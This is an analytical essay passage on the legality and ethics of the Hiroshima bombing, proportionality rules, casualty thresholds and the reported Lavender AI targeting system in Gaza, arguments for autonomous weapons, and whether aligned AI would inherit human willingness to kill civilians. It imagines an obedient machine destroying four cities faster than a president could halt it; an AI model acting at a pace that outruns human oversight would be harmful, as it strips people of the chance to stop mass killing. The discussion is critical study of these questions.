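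Truman took responsibility for the bombing, possibly more than was his. In a speech he wrote for a dinner of journalists in December 1945, he called it a decision for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". He said that he and Stimson had weighed it prayerfully, and that "the President had to decide". Wellerstein thinks the speech misrepresents what happened in several ways but that its language shows real distress. Truman sent a close aide a copy inscribed "in fear and trembling". He also kept the rule that Marshall had written on Groves's report, and for the rest of his presidency he largely denied the armed forces access to the weapons.

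## What does proportionality require, and can the judgement be handed to a machine?

In 1945 no treaty set out how an attacker should weigh civilian deaths against military gain. States agreed on a rule in 1977, in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", injury to civilians or damage to civilian objects "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who edited the Red Cross's study of the customary law of war, conclude that state practice has made the rule binding both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts.

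### The parts of the test

Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker could foresee. If a pilot bombs an ammunition store and the blast sets off fuel that a neighbour had hidden in his cellar, killing forty people, those deaths do not make the attack disproportionate if nobody could have known about the fuel. But an officer who expects to kill forty people in order to destroy one lorry breaks the rule even if the street turns out to be empty.

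The advantage has to be military, and fairly definite and close. Silencing a gun that is firing on troops qualifies, but a hope that the enemy's government will lose heart is too vague. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that it would judge the advantage from an attack as a whole and not only from its isolated parts. This affects how to judge a campaign of a thousand strikes.

Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "excessive". In April 2007 a student on a training course for American army lawyers asked a panel of experts whether there was any consensus on its meaning. Their answers ranged from harm that would shock the conscience to harm that was merely unreasonable. Those are very different standards, since killing ten civilians to destroy one mortar might be unreasonable without shocking many consciences.

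Courts handle the vagueness by imagining a reasonable commander. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo. Its test was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. This standard protects a commander who misjudges in good faith, but not one who deliberately avoids learning the facts. Conviction is harder to obtain at the International Criminal Court, because its statute requires the harm to have been "clearly" excessive.

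An attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful. As the report of an ICRC expert meeting explains, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. If waiting an hour would let a family leave the building and would not disadvantage the attacker, the attacker has to wait.

Governments face a separate proportionality test when they decide whether to go to war or continue one. They have to judge whether the goal of the whole war is worth the harm the war will do. A country may have ample reason to resist an invasion and still act unlawfully when it flattens a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper. The officer planning that strike has to apply the test for attacks.

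### Hiroshima under today's law

According to an ICRC casebook, lawyers assess proportionality only after establishing that the target is lawful. Proportionality does not apply to an attack aimed at civilians, because no military advantage could make it lawful.

Katherine McKinney, Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner apply these rules to 1945 in Lawfare's *Hiroshima and the Myths of Military Targets and Unconditional Surrender* (2020) and conclude that a similar attack today would violate distinction, proportionality and the duty to take precautions. Their evidence on distinction is strong. The Target Committee advised against aiming at industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges of cities, and recommended dropping the first bomb on the city centre. The bomber's crew chose a bridge in the middle of Hiroshima as their aiming point. The munitions factories on the outskirts survived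 largely intact, and fewer than one in ten of the dead were military personnel.

McKinney, Sagan and Weiner also say that killing civilians was the main purpose of the attack. Arguing that the planners meant to destroy a city and not its people would be a weak defence under the 1977 protocol, because Article 51 also prohibits violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. It further prohibits bombing a city as though separate military objectives scattered through it were a single target, and a defender of the attack would have to describe Hiroshima's depot, docks and army headquarters in that way.

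Even if the headquarters really had been the target, the attack would have failed the proportionality test, because the headquarters was of modest value and the bomb immediately killed more than 70,000 people. The test should not count a gain as large and indirect as ending the war, though a defender may say that no military advantage is greater. If it did, any massacre that might frighten a government into surrender could pass, and the rule would protect nobody.

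The bombings may have been unlawful even in 1945. Crimes of War (2009) records that in 1963 the Tokyo District Court ruled in *Shimoda* that the bombings broke the law of the time, which included the Hague Convention of 1907. McKinney and her co-authors found no evidence that anyone in Truman's administration had carried out a formal legal analysis.

They also apply the test for wars. They argue that Truman's demand for unconditional surrender was indefensible because enforcing it would have required a terrible invasion, and that a government cannot justify an attack by pointing to losses its own unjust demand would cause. This is the weaker part of their case, though their finding on distinction does not depend on it. They admit that the law on how wars may end is poorly developed. People living under Japanese occupation also had good reason to want more than a compromise peace.

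### Turning the test into numbers

Modern air forces more often attack thousands of separate targets inside a city than the city itself, so there are more decisions about proportionality to make than there were in 1945. An air force that strikes hundreds of targets a day cannot debate each one at length. Its staff estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to kill, given the building, the bomb and the number of people they think are inside. They then compare the estimate with a casualty threshold, which is set in advance and is the highest number of expected civilian deaths that an officer at a given level of command may approve. Above that number, somebody more senior must decide.

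In principle, a threshold only determines who decides whether to strike. An officer with authority to risk twenty civilian lives should still refuse a strike expected to kill ten civilians if the target is only a lookout. But busy officers may come to treat any estimate below the limit as proof that the strike is proportionate.

The most detailed evidence on how thresholds work comes from Israel. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli rules have four levels, which allow no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to twenty. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only if they expected to harm no civilians. They sometimes accepted a risk to five, and rarely to ten or more.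 At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas-led attackers killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel, the high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk twenty civilians in each strike, even to hit a fighter of the lowest rank.

One family's case illustrates the change. In 2014 the air force wanted to destroy the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a militia allied with Hamas. Officers telephoned two neighbours, then dropped a small warning charge on the roof, and everyone got out. On 10 October 2023 the air force bombed a house he was visiting without any warning. According to his brother, the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy.

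A senior officer told the *Times* that the army had believed Israel's existence was at stake. He also said, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, that carrying out thousands of strikes quickly meant passing approval power down the ranks. A grave threat can make it more important to stop each enemy fighter, so raising the limit is not automatically unlawful. That argument is strongest for fighters who were attacking Israel on October 7, and much weaker for a junior fighter at home with his relatives several weeks later. By then the army had halved the limit for junior fighters but still kept it well above the pre-war norm.

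A threshold also depends on the estimate that staff compare with it, and the Israeli estimates were often crude. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used mobile phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents had left. Officers then typically assumed that the same share had left any particular building. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports finding similar data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, where the army had apparently published it by mistake. A soldier told The Washington Post that for one group of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the software showed a green light if it estimated occupancy at 25 per cent or less, and a commander then decided whether to bomb.

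If 40 people used to live in a block and three-quarters of the district's phones are now inactive, the formula estimates that ten people remain, well below a threshold of fifteen. But if the phones are inactive because the power is off, all 40 residents may still be inside, perhaps with relatives who have come to shelter with them. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong estimates. The Israeli army could hardly check the estimates, because it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed.

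### Lavender

The most disputed claims concern how the army chose people to bomb. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described an AI program called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

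According to Abraham, the officers knew that the program made errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to a militant group. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man had entered his family home, and the air force usually bombed him there at night. Two of the sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, according to an account of the investigation in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

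Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explain how such a program works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research on Lavender. The program starts with data on a small number of confirmed militants, then gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely their data resemble the militants' data. The army can pick a cut-off and treat everybody above it as a target. Lowering the cut-off produces more targets and probably more mistakes, so whoever sets it also decides how many civilians the army will mistake for fighters.

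Sources told the *Post* that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing address or telephone number, could raise a person's score. The war displaced most of Gaza's population. If the program still counted changes of address after that, it was treating civilians' forced displacement as a sign of militancy.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this account. In a statement to *The Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database". It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that analysts had to verify each target independently, and that commanders assessed the proportionality of each strike individually.

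Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. Kingsley also describes Lavender as a database of the telephone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Some officers said they confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never its policy. The scoring that three people familiar with the systems described to the *Post* is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist. The *Post* also reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, reduced this to one when the war began, and sometimes attacked with none.

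The raised threshold is the best-established claim. The *Times* verified the orders with officers who knew them, and the army acknowledges that its rules of engagement changed. The error rate and the 20-second figure come from Abraham's sources, but sources told the *Post* that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, in which soldiers describe the targeting methods. The film adds testimony but is not independent of Abraham's earlier work.

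If the error rate is right and applies to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. These errors matter more legally than the threshold does. Killing a man who is not a fighter brings no military advantage, so there is no advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt is enough, but a known error rate of one in ten is at least a strong reason to spend more than 20 seconds on each case.

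### A thousand approved strikes

In this invented example, an army sets its threshold at 15 civilian deaths per strike and locates 1,000 low-ranking fighters at home. For each fighter, an officer estimates that a strike will kill no more than 15 civilians, and approves it.

1,000 strikes × 15 civilians = up to 15,000 civilian deaths

Each approval stays within the limit, but if one target in ten is not a fighter, 100 of the strikes achieve nothing. Those strikes may kill up to 1,500 bystanders, as well as the 100 people the army wrongly marked.

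Accepting 15 civilian deaths for one fighter does not justify 15,000 for 1,000 fighters unless every fighter's death brings the same advantage. The threshold limits the harm but does not measure the advantage. Killing the first hundred might break up an offensive, while killing the last hundred might achieve very little because the enemy has already replaced them. Somebody has to look at the strikes together to judge this, which would also expose shared errors. If every estimate relies on phone signals, a power failure makes them all too low at once, so the errors do not average out.

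In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an opinionated essay for +972, Ben Daniel argues that something like this happened in Gaza, and that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate and legally defensible decisions. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. By February 2026, Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Israeli military officials had long disputed the ministry's figures, but in January 2026 they reportedly accepted a toll of about 70,000.

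Ben Daniel regards the campaign as genocide, a charge Israel denies. His evidence does not establish his claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The fire raid on Tokyo killed more people in a single night, without a list of individual targets. He is more persuasive about the form the violence took, because with enough targets an army can destroy most of a territory through strikes that officers approve one at a time.

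Late on 8 October the Israeli command limited the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger to 500 a day, and two days later it removed the limit. Military officials described the rule as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the West Point military academy, thought officers might read it as a quota to fill. The limit was also very high, since 500 a day comes to 15,000 in a month. It is the only limit in Kingsley's account that applied to the whole campaign rather than to a single strike.

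Whoever set the threshold bears the most responsibility for the 15,000 deaths in the invented example. They didn't choose the individual victims, but they could calculate the total, and they decided that it might be acceptable to kill 15 bystanders for one junior fighter. An officer who approves a strike is still responsible for it if a reasonable commander would have refused. Orders may partly excuse a junior officer who lacks the time or information to question the threshold, but they don't excuse the people who issued them.

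Erich Riesen, a philosopher who wants armed forces to go on developing autonomous weapons, takes a similar view in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He imagines an international body setting a standard that allows too high a share of civilian deaths. If the manufacturer meets that standard and the operator uses the weapon as intended, he thinks the body is to blame for the resulting deaths. A threshold can at least be traced to a particular decision. Somebody issued the Israeli order at a recorded time, whereas it is hard to say who chose to destroy Nagasaki.

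### The case for letting a machine decide

Lavender recommended targets and left the decision to officers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that some decisions to fire would be better made without a human. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, while a robot feels none of these and does not need to shoot first to save its own life. He cites a 2006 survey by an army mental health team, in which fewer than half of the American soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin thinks robots could behave better in war than human soldiers, though not perfectly.

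The Israeli evidence supports him up to a point. Five senior officers told the *Times* that the mood in the army after 7 October was *harbu darbu*, an expression for attacking an enemy without restraint. A machine would not have shared that mood and would have kept applying the old limits until someone changed its settings. But the high command changed the limits within hours, and a machine would have applied the new ones just as consistently. That consistency protects civilians from a vengeful sergeant, but not from commanders who set rules that are too permissive.

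It is widely accepted that armed forces should not expose their own soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and Riesen extends this principle to guilt and psychological harm. He argues that if an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as reliably as a drone with a human operator, a country fighting a just war ought to use it, because fewer soldiers would have to live with having killed. He adds that machines can be used more cautiously. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian who keeps a gun for protection, whereas a robot can wait, because its destruction would be only a financial loss. Commanders could therefore require more certainty about a target before a machine fires than before a soldier does, and accept fewer civilian deaths.

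All of this depends on whether the weapon would obey the law, which Riesen accepts is still an open question. The answer probably differs from one weapon to another. Israel's Harpy circles over an area and dives at military radars, so its attacks seldom require weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A drone hunting for fighters in an apartment block would require that judgement on almost every flight.

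Better performance in each strike might also fail to reduce the total harm. The army told the *Post* that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". That could be true of the average strike even if the tools increased the total harm of the war. If software halves the deaths per strike but the army carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many people die. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel, another Israeli AI system, produced 100 a day. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues that finding targets faster makes wars shorter and so saves lives. That may be true of some wars, but the war in Gaza was in its fifteenth month when the *Post* published his remark.

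### Lives and advantage have no common unit

Part of the proportionality judgement suits a machine quite well. Software can estimate that a strike will kill eight people, and investigators can later compare the estimate with the number who died. It might also estimate that destroying a bridge will delay an enemy column by a day. But no amount of data can establish how many lives a day's delay is worth. Either a person has to set that number, or the software has to learn it from past decisions, in which case it will copy the judgements of earlier commanders. Software trained on Israeli approvals from late 2023 would treat the deaths of twenty civilians as acceptable in a strike on one very junior fighter.

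Commanders have no common unit for civilian harm and military advantage either, but they compare the two anyway, often inconsistently. Riesen thinks people could decide ahead of time how much harm is acceptable in different situations and build weapons that apply those decisions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only machines have trouble with the comparison. But under Riesen's plan people would still make the judgement, earlier and with less knowledge of the circumstances.

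Those circumstances can change quickly. An army might decide on Monday that destroying a bridge is worth five civilian lives because enemy tanks will cross it on Wednesday. By Tuesday night the tanks may have taken another road, and the bridge may be full of refugees. A commander who hears this can call off the attack, unless the weapon has already been launched and has no radio link, like the drones over Zaporizhzhia.

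Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly answer that people also act on outdated information. In November 2023 the Israeli air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A weapon with good sensors might have detected that he was gone. Its designers could also confine it to a small area and a few hours, and make it hold fire whenever something unexpected happens. Such limits are practical against radars or ships. In a crowded city, unexpected things would happen so often that the weapon would rarely fire, and its owners would be under pressure to loosen the settings.

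### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines could not make moral judgements, because software follows rules and no list of rules can capture morality. The claim that software follows a list of rules no longer fits many current AI systems, which learn from examples, although that does not show that they choose well.

They also gave an argument that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A soldier might join a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill as many of them as he can, yet obey every rule and kill only lawful targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him because of his reasons for killing. An autonomous weapon does not have bad reasons, but it has no moral reasons either. It cannot understand why it is permissible to attack a fighter and wrong to attack a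 child.

Riesen answers that the weapon is not an agent, so it makes no sense to look for its reasons. It carries out the decisions of the people who built and sent it, and those people can have good reasons or bad ones. An artillery shell also lacks moral understanding, and nobody objects to it on that ground. This is mostly right, but the comparison with a shell is closer for some weapons than others. A gunner chooses where the shell will land. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon to hunt for fighters has reasons for attacking that kind of person, but may have none for attacking the particular man the software picks out.

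The objection therefore has some force against weapons that select people, but it seems very unlikely to outweigh saving many lives. If the hateful soldier accidentally killed half as many bystanders as his decent comrades, the villagers in his path would have good reason to prefer him.

### Death by algorithm

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, asked governments to pause the development of lethal autonomous robots. He argued that a machine reduces a human being to data and kills him without anyone having considered whether this particular person has to die. The victim also has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns considered this an affront to dignity even when the victim was a fighter whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

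The obvious reply is that people being bombed have never had that chance. The crew over Hiroshima were human, and they considered none of the people below them as individuals. Heyns could consistently say that the bombing was an affront to dignity too, but then having a human make the decision is not enough to satisfy his objection.

A civilian might also care more about the odds of being killed than about who decides. It would be sensible to prefer a 1% chance of being killed by a machine to a 2% chance of being killed by a soldier. Heyns's objection is more convincing as a complaint about what an army owes to the people it singles out. An army that scores everyone in a territory and bombs those with high scores has not considered them as people in any serious sense. That complaint applies almost as much when an officer gives the final approval as when software does, if the officer takes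 20 seconds and checks only that the target is a man.

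## Would a machine that acts on human values repeat what humans have done?

An officer's approval protects the people in a strike's path only if the officer has decent standards. The inheritance argument extends the same worry to machines. It holds that a machine acting on human values would take over the human readiness to use mass-casualty force, so Hiroshima is a warning about AI that works exactly as its makers intended. In full, the argument runs:

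1. Humans have used mass-casualty force against civilians, and many people still approve of it.
2. What people do and approve of shows what they value.
3. An aligned machine acts on human values.
4. So an aligned machine would use mass-casualty force whenever humans would.
5. Machines can act faster than humans and on a larger scale.
6. So an aligned machine would do what humans did in 1945, faster and on a larger scale.

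Premise 2 is the weakest, and it usually goes unstated. People often do things they disapprove of, and when they are angry they approve of things they later regret. The first half of premise 1 is documented, and the second half is a claim about public opinion that researchers have tested quite thoroughly.

### Hiroshima moved to Iran

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans told pollsters they approved of the atomic bombings. By 2015, only 46 per cent thought the bombings had been right, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported that 35 per cent called them justified in a Pew survey before the 80th anniversary. *Moral Character or Character of War?* describes a September 1945 poll in which 54 per cent backed using both bombs on cities and another 23 per cent wished the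 United States had quickly dropped many more before Japan could surrender.

The fall in approval might reflect a change of principle or only the passage of time, since Japan is now a close ally and the hatreds of the war have faded. The American political scientists Sagan and Valentino tried to find out which by putting people in a position like Truman's. In a July 2015 experiment, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story about a war with Iran.

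The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the story that survey respondents read. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor, though the story does not mention this. The United States invades, and the fighting stalls after 10,000 American soldiers have died. The president can order the army on to Tehran, where 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians, to shock the Iranian government into unconditional surrender. Different groups of respondents read about different bombings.

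| Strike offered as the alternative to the invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

The researchers also asked whether people would support the president if he ordered the strike, even if they would have chosen otherwise. About 59 per cent said they would support a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million.

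Making the strike nuclear reduced support by about 11 points, and multiplying the deaths by twenty reduced it by another 8. The respondents therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, but many had no firm objection to killing civilians. An aversion to nuclear weapons would not restrain a government that could kill as many people with conventional bombs or cheap drones.

Revenge seems to be part of the explanation. Sagan and Valentino found that belief in retribution was strongly related to support for the nuclear strike. A large majority of its supporters said the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government, though the people of Mashhad include children, who could not have done so.

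Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear attacks. *Kettles of Hawks*, a survey experiment by Dill, Sagan and Valentino in four countries, found Israelis the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the French and Americans about equal, and the British the least willing. In each country a majority or near-majority would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than the conventional options, although support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. An article for Lawfare reports a majority or near-majority in favour in China too. Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, and found that people were about as willing to approve of a nuclear attack by an ally as one by their own government. They were less willing when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner.

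*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the newest version of the Iran experiment, surveyed 2,957 American adults online in 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. When the story gave no number, 13.8 per cent chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. More than a fifth chose the strike to save 100 soldiers, and half chose it to save 40,000.

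About 70 per cent of the choices in 2024 were for continuing the ground war. Support for the alternative reached 50 per cent only at twice the troop losses that had produced a majority in 2015. Americans may have become more reluctant, but the 2024 sample came from a paid online panel balanced between the two main parties, so the comparison isn't reliable.

### Questions that change the answer

Sagan and Valentino offered their respondents two courses of action, and critics thought this produced the result. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated the experiment with some changes. Some respondents read the story and then said in their own words what the United States should do. Most rejected both the invasion and the bombing, and proposed negotiating, withdrawing or attacking military targets from the air, according to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university.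 Many were incredulous that anyone would consider attacking a city full of civilians. More than 80 per cent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of an attack.

Sagan and Valentino had themselves tested a third option, modelled on the offer about the emperor that Truman never made. It would have let Ayatollah Khamenei stay on as a spiritual leader without political power and spared him a war crimes trial. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1 per cent of respondents accepted the deal, and the share choosing the nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 people, fell to 40.3 per cent.

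The two sets of results are compatible. The open question shows what people would propose if they were in charge, while the forced choice shows what they would tolerate if their leaders told them there were no other options. Wartime leaders do present choices this way. Stimson's 1947 article gave the public much the same two options, an invasion or the bomb, and most Americans accepted that account for decades. The forced choice is therefore a fair test of whether the public would stop a president, but it doesn't reliably show what the public values.

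The order of the questions also affected people's answers. Halfway through the 2024 survey, the researchers gave everybody the same three options: the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 and a nuclear strike killing 2 million. Of the people who had first considered only the smaller strike, 32.2 per cent now chose one of the two nuclear options, compared with 40 per cent of those who had first considered only the larger one. The researchers had assigned the first question at random, so considering the larger strike first apparently led nearly eight more people in a hundred to choose a nuclear option by making 100,000 deaths look moderate; one respondent described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain".

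The 2024 survey puts more weight on a different comparison. In the group that started with the larger strike, support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent once the smaller strike was available. Some of that rise is consistent, because a person can think an invasion is better than killing 2 million people but worse than killing 100,000. The gap between the two groups is harder to defend, since by then both were answering the same question about the same war.

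Carpenter and Montgomery found a similar effect on beliefs about the law. People who had just worked through the Iran story were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. Respondents were also much less likely to approve of the strike when asked to think about law and ethics before choosing.

It's not clear how long the effect of a moral reminder would last in a real crisis. In a 2025 study, Sagan and Valentino presented arguments for and against nuclear use together, as people would hear them in a public debate. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, legal and moral arguments had fairly small effects. Even after hearing the other side, people were still swayed by the argument that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against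 the United States or its allies.

Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Many people approve of mass killing when they believe the only alternative is to lose large numbers of their own soldiers, but far fewer would suggest it unprompted.

### Three meanings of "human values"

Premise 3, that an aligned machine acts on human values, depends on what "aligned" means. The philosopher Iason Gabriel pointed out in 2020 that people use the word for several different aims. An aligned machine might follow its user's instructions, act on the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, or act on the values people would hold if they were well informed and had thought carefully. These three machines would have behaved quite differently in the summer of 1945.

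A machine that simply followed instructions would have carried out the order of 25 July and bombed Hiroshima, then Nagasaki. A slightly more sophisticated machine, which tried to do what Truman meant, might have hesitated, because his diary suggests that he wanted a purely military target and no city on the target list was one. If it had reported this mismatch to Truman, it would have helped him in a way that none of his advisers did.

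The inheritance argument holds for an obedient machine, but such a machine acts on the wishes of whoever gives it orders rather than on the values of humanity, so one that obeyed a pacifist would never attack anyone.

Premise 5, about speed and scale, is most alarming here. Truman had time to halt the atomic bombing because the Americans had only a few bombs and needed days to prepare each one. If an obedient machine had held a bomb for each of the four cities on the target list, it could have destroyed them all before the president saw a photograph of the damage.

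If a machine learned human values from what people do, its behaviour would depend heavily on which years its designers thought relevant. By August 1945, American bombers had burnt down dozens of Japanese cities. A machine trained only on the months of that campaign would reasonably infer that people accepted killing 100,000 civilians in a raid. If its training data also covered the eight decades since, the data would include many wars and no further nuclear attacks.

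Surveys measure stated preferences and are easier to collect, but they would not settle the matter. If the designers went by what a majority of Sagan and Valentino's respondents preferred, the machine would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers but would refuse to kill 2 million, whereas if they went by what a majority would approve of, it would kill either number. It might also learn that killing five foreign civilians to save one American soldier is acceptable. At that ratio, it could kill a million people to save 200,000 soldiers, which very few of the respondents can have had in mind.

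Majority rule also removes a safeguard, the chance that someone will refuse. If 56 per cent of people would choose a nuclear strike, then 44 per cent would not, and some of those people will be officers and pilots. If three people picked at random all had to agree to a strike, only about one group in six would do so, whereas a machine built to follow the majority would strike every time. This safeguard shouldn't be overstated, since dozens of people had to cooperate in 1945 and all of them did. Armies select and train people to cooperate, but they can't remove every doubter.

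The surveys also polled only Americans, the side with the bomb. If human preferences include those of the people in Mashhad, the strike looks much less popular. Pollsters in 1945 didn't ask the people of Hiroshima either. An attack can match what most Americans want even if most of the people it affects oppose it.

**Values on reflection.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should pursue what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the idea. The AI would work out what people would agree on if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish they were, and it would act on that agreement. Where moral disagreement was fundamental, the AI would look for shared principles for handling it.

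A machine of this kind would estimate what Truman would have wanted if he had known that Hiroshima was a city full of families and that a second bomb would follow within days. He halted the atomic bombing once he knew, which is some evidence of what he would have wanted. The evidence is imperfect because Japan had by then offered to surrender, so he had less to gain from another attack.

Experiments give limited support to the same conclusion. In studies that Schwartz reviews, thinking about ethics lowers support for a strike, and so does vivid information about what it would do to civilians, but none of the studies found that support disappeared. Historians who know far more about 1945 than Truman did still disagree about whether he was right, and some philosophers would accept Stimson's lesser-evil argument if his figures were correct. If well-informed people never agree, Yudkowsky's machine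 would have to rely on principles for handling disagreement, and nobody knows what those would imply for Hiroshima.

So the argument fails for this third kind of machine, because approval in anger or ignorance is not evidence of what people would approve of after reflection. But the machine could still use mass-casualty force. It would bomb a city if reflection favoured saving the most lives and bombing the city would actually do so.

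### Is success more dangerous than failure?

Some people who accept the inheritance argument conclude that it would be better not to learn how to align AI at all, even if unaligned AI would cause human extinction. They argue that an AI that cared nothing for humans might kill everyone but would have no reason to make anyone suffer, while an AI that served a human master might keep the master's enemies alive to torment them, perhaps for a very long time. In their view, most people, including powerful people, have some group they would like to see suffer.

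One published answer is that hatred usually rests on a mistake. A tyrant persecutes a minority because he wrongly fears it, or because persecution wins him support. A superintelligent machine working for him would know the minority was harmless and have better ways to win support, so it would have no reason to persecute anyone.

This answer is right about some hatred. Better information might change the minds of respondents who blamed ordinary Iranians for not overthrowing their government. The answer is less convincing about people who value punishment for its own sake. The 2024 survey included eight questions about punitive attitudes, including whether some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who gave punitive answers to at least five of the eight were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who gave none or one. More information about Iran might not change the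 minds of the more punitive group.

The same survey provides a better reply to the pessimists. When the story did not mention American deaths, no more than 20 per cent of even the most punitive respondents chose a nuclear strike. When 100 soldiers were at risk, more than 40 per cent of that group did. Women were more likely than men to choose a strike when the story said how many soldiers would die, and less likely when it didn't. Most supporters seem to have wanted to protect their own side and cared too little about everybody else. That is a grave fault, as it was in 1945, but a machine that shared it would have no motive for torturing people indefinitely. The pessimists' argument requires that many people want suffering for its own sake, and these surveys do not show that many do.

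Their conclusion is also far too strong. If the danger is that the wrong people will control an aligned AI, the natural response is to worry about who controls it. Letting everyone die would prevent the torture, but it would also end the lives of billions of people whom almost nobody wants to torment.

### Machines with better values than ours

A milder position is that human preferences are the wrong target for AI and that someone should look for a better one. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) argue from humanity's moral record that an AI that faithfully served human preferences might be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one.

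Their main interest is in evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origins of a value to cast doubt on it. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce and had no tendency to favour true moral beliefs.

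Philosophers have made such arguments against retribution and egoistic values, among others. Retribution is one of the values that best predict support for bombing Mashhad, so a machine whose designers discounted it would be less likely to repeat Hiroshima. A similar explanation could apply to valuing compatriots more than strangers, since looking after one's own group had obvious advantages for early humans.

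An argument that discredits values because evolution shaped them is hard to limit. Natural selection presumably also shaped parents' love for their children and the horror people feel at seeing a child burned. If its influence discredits every value it shaped, we have no values left by which to condemn the bombing. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the most ambitious debunking arguments would make the alignment problem insoluble, because nobody could make even a reasonable guess at the right values. They regard these arguments as arguably the least plausible, and favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which different moral views would each have some influence over what the AI does.

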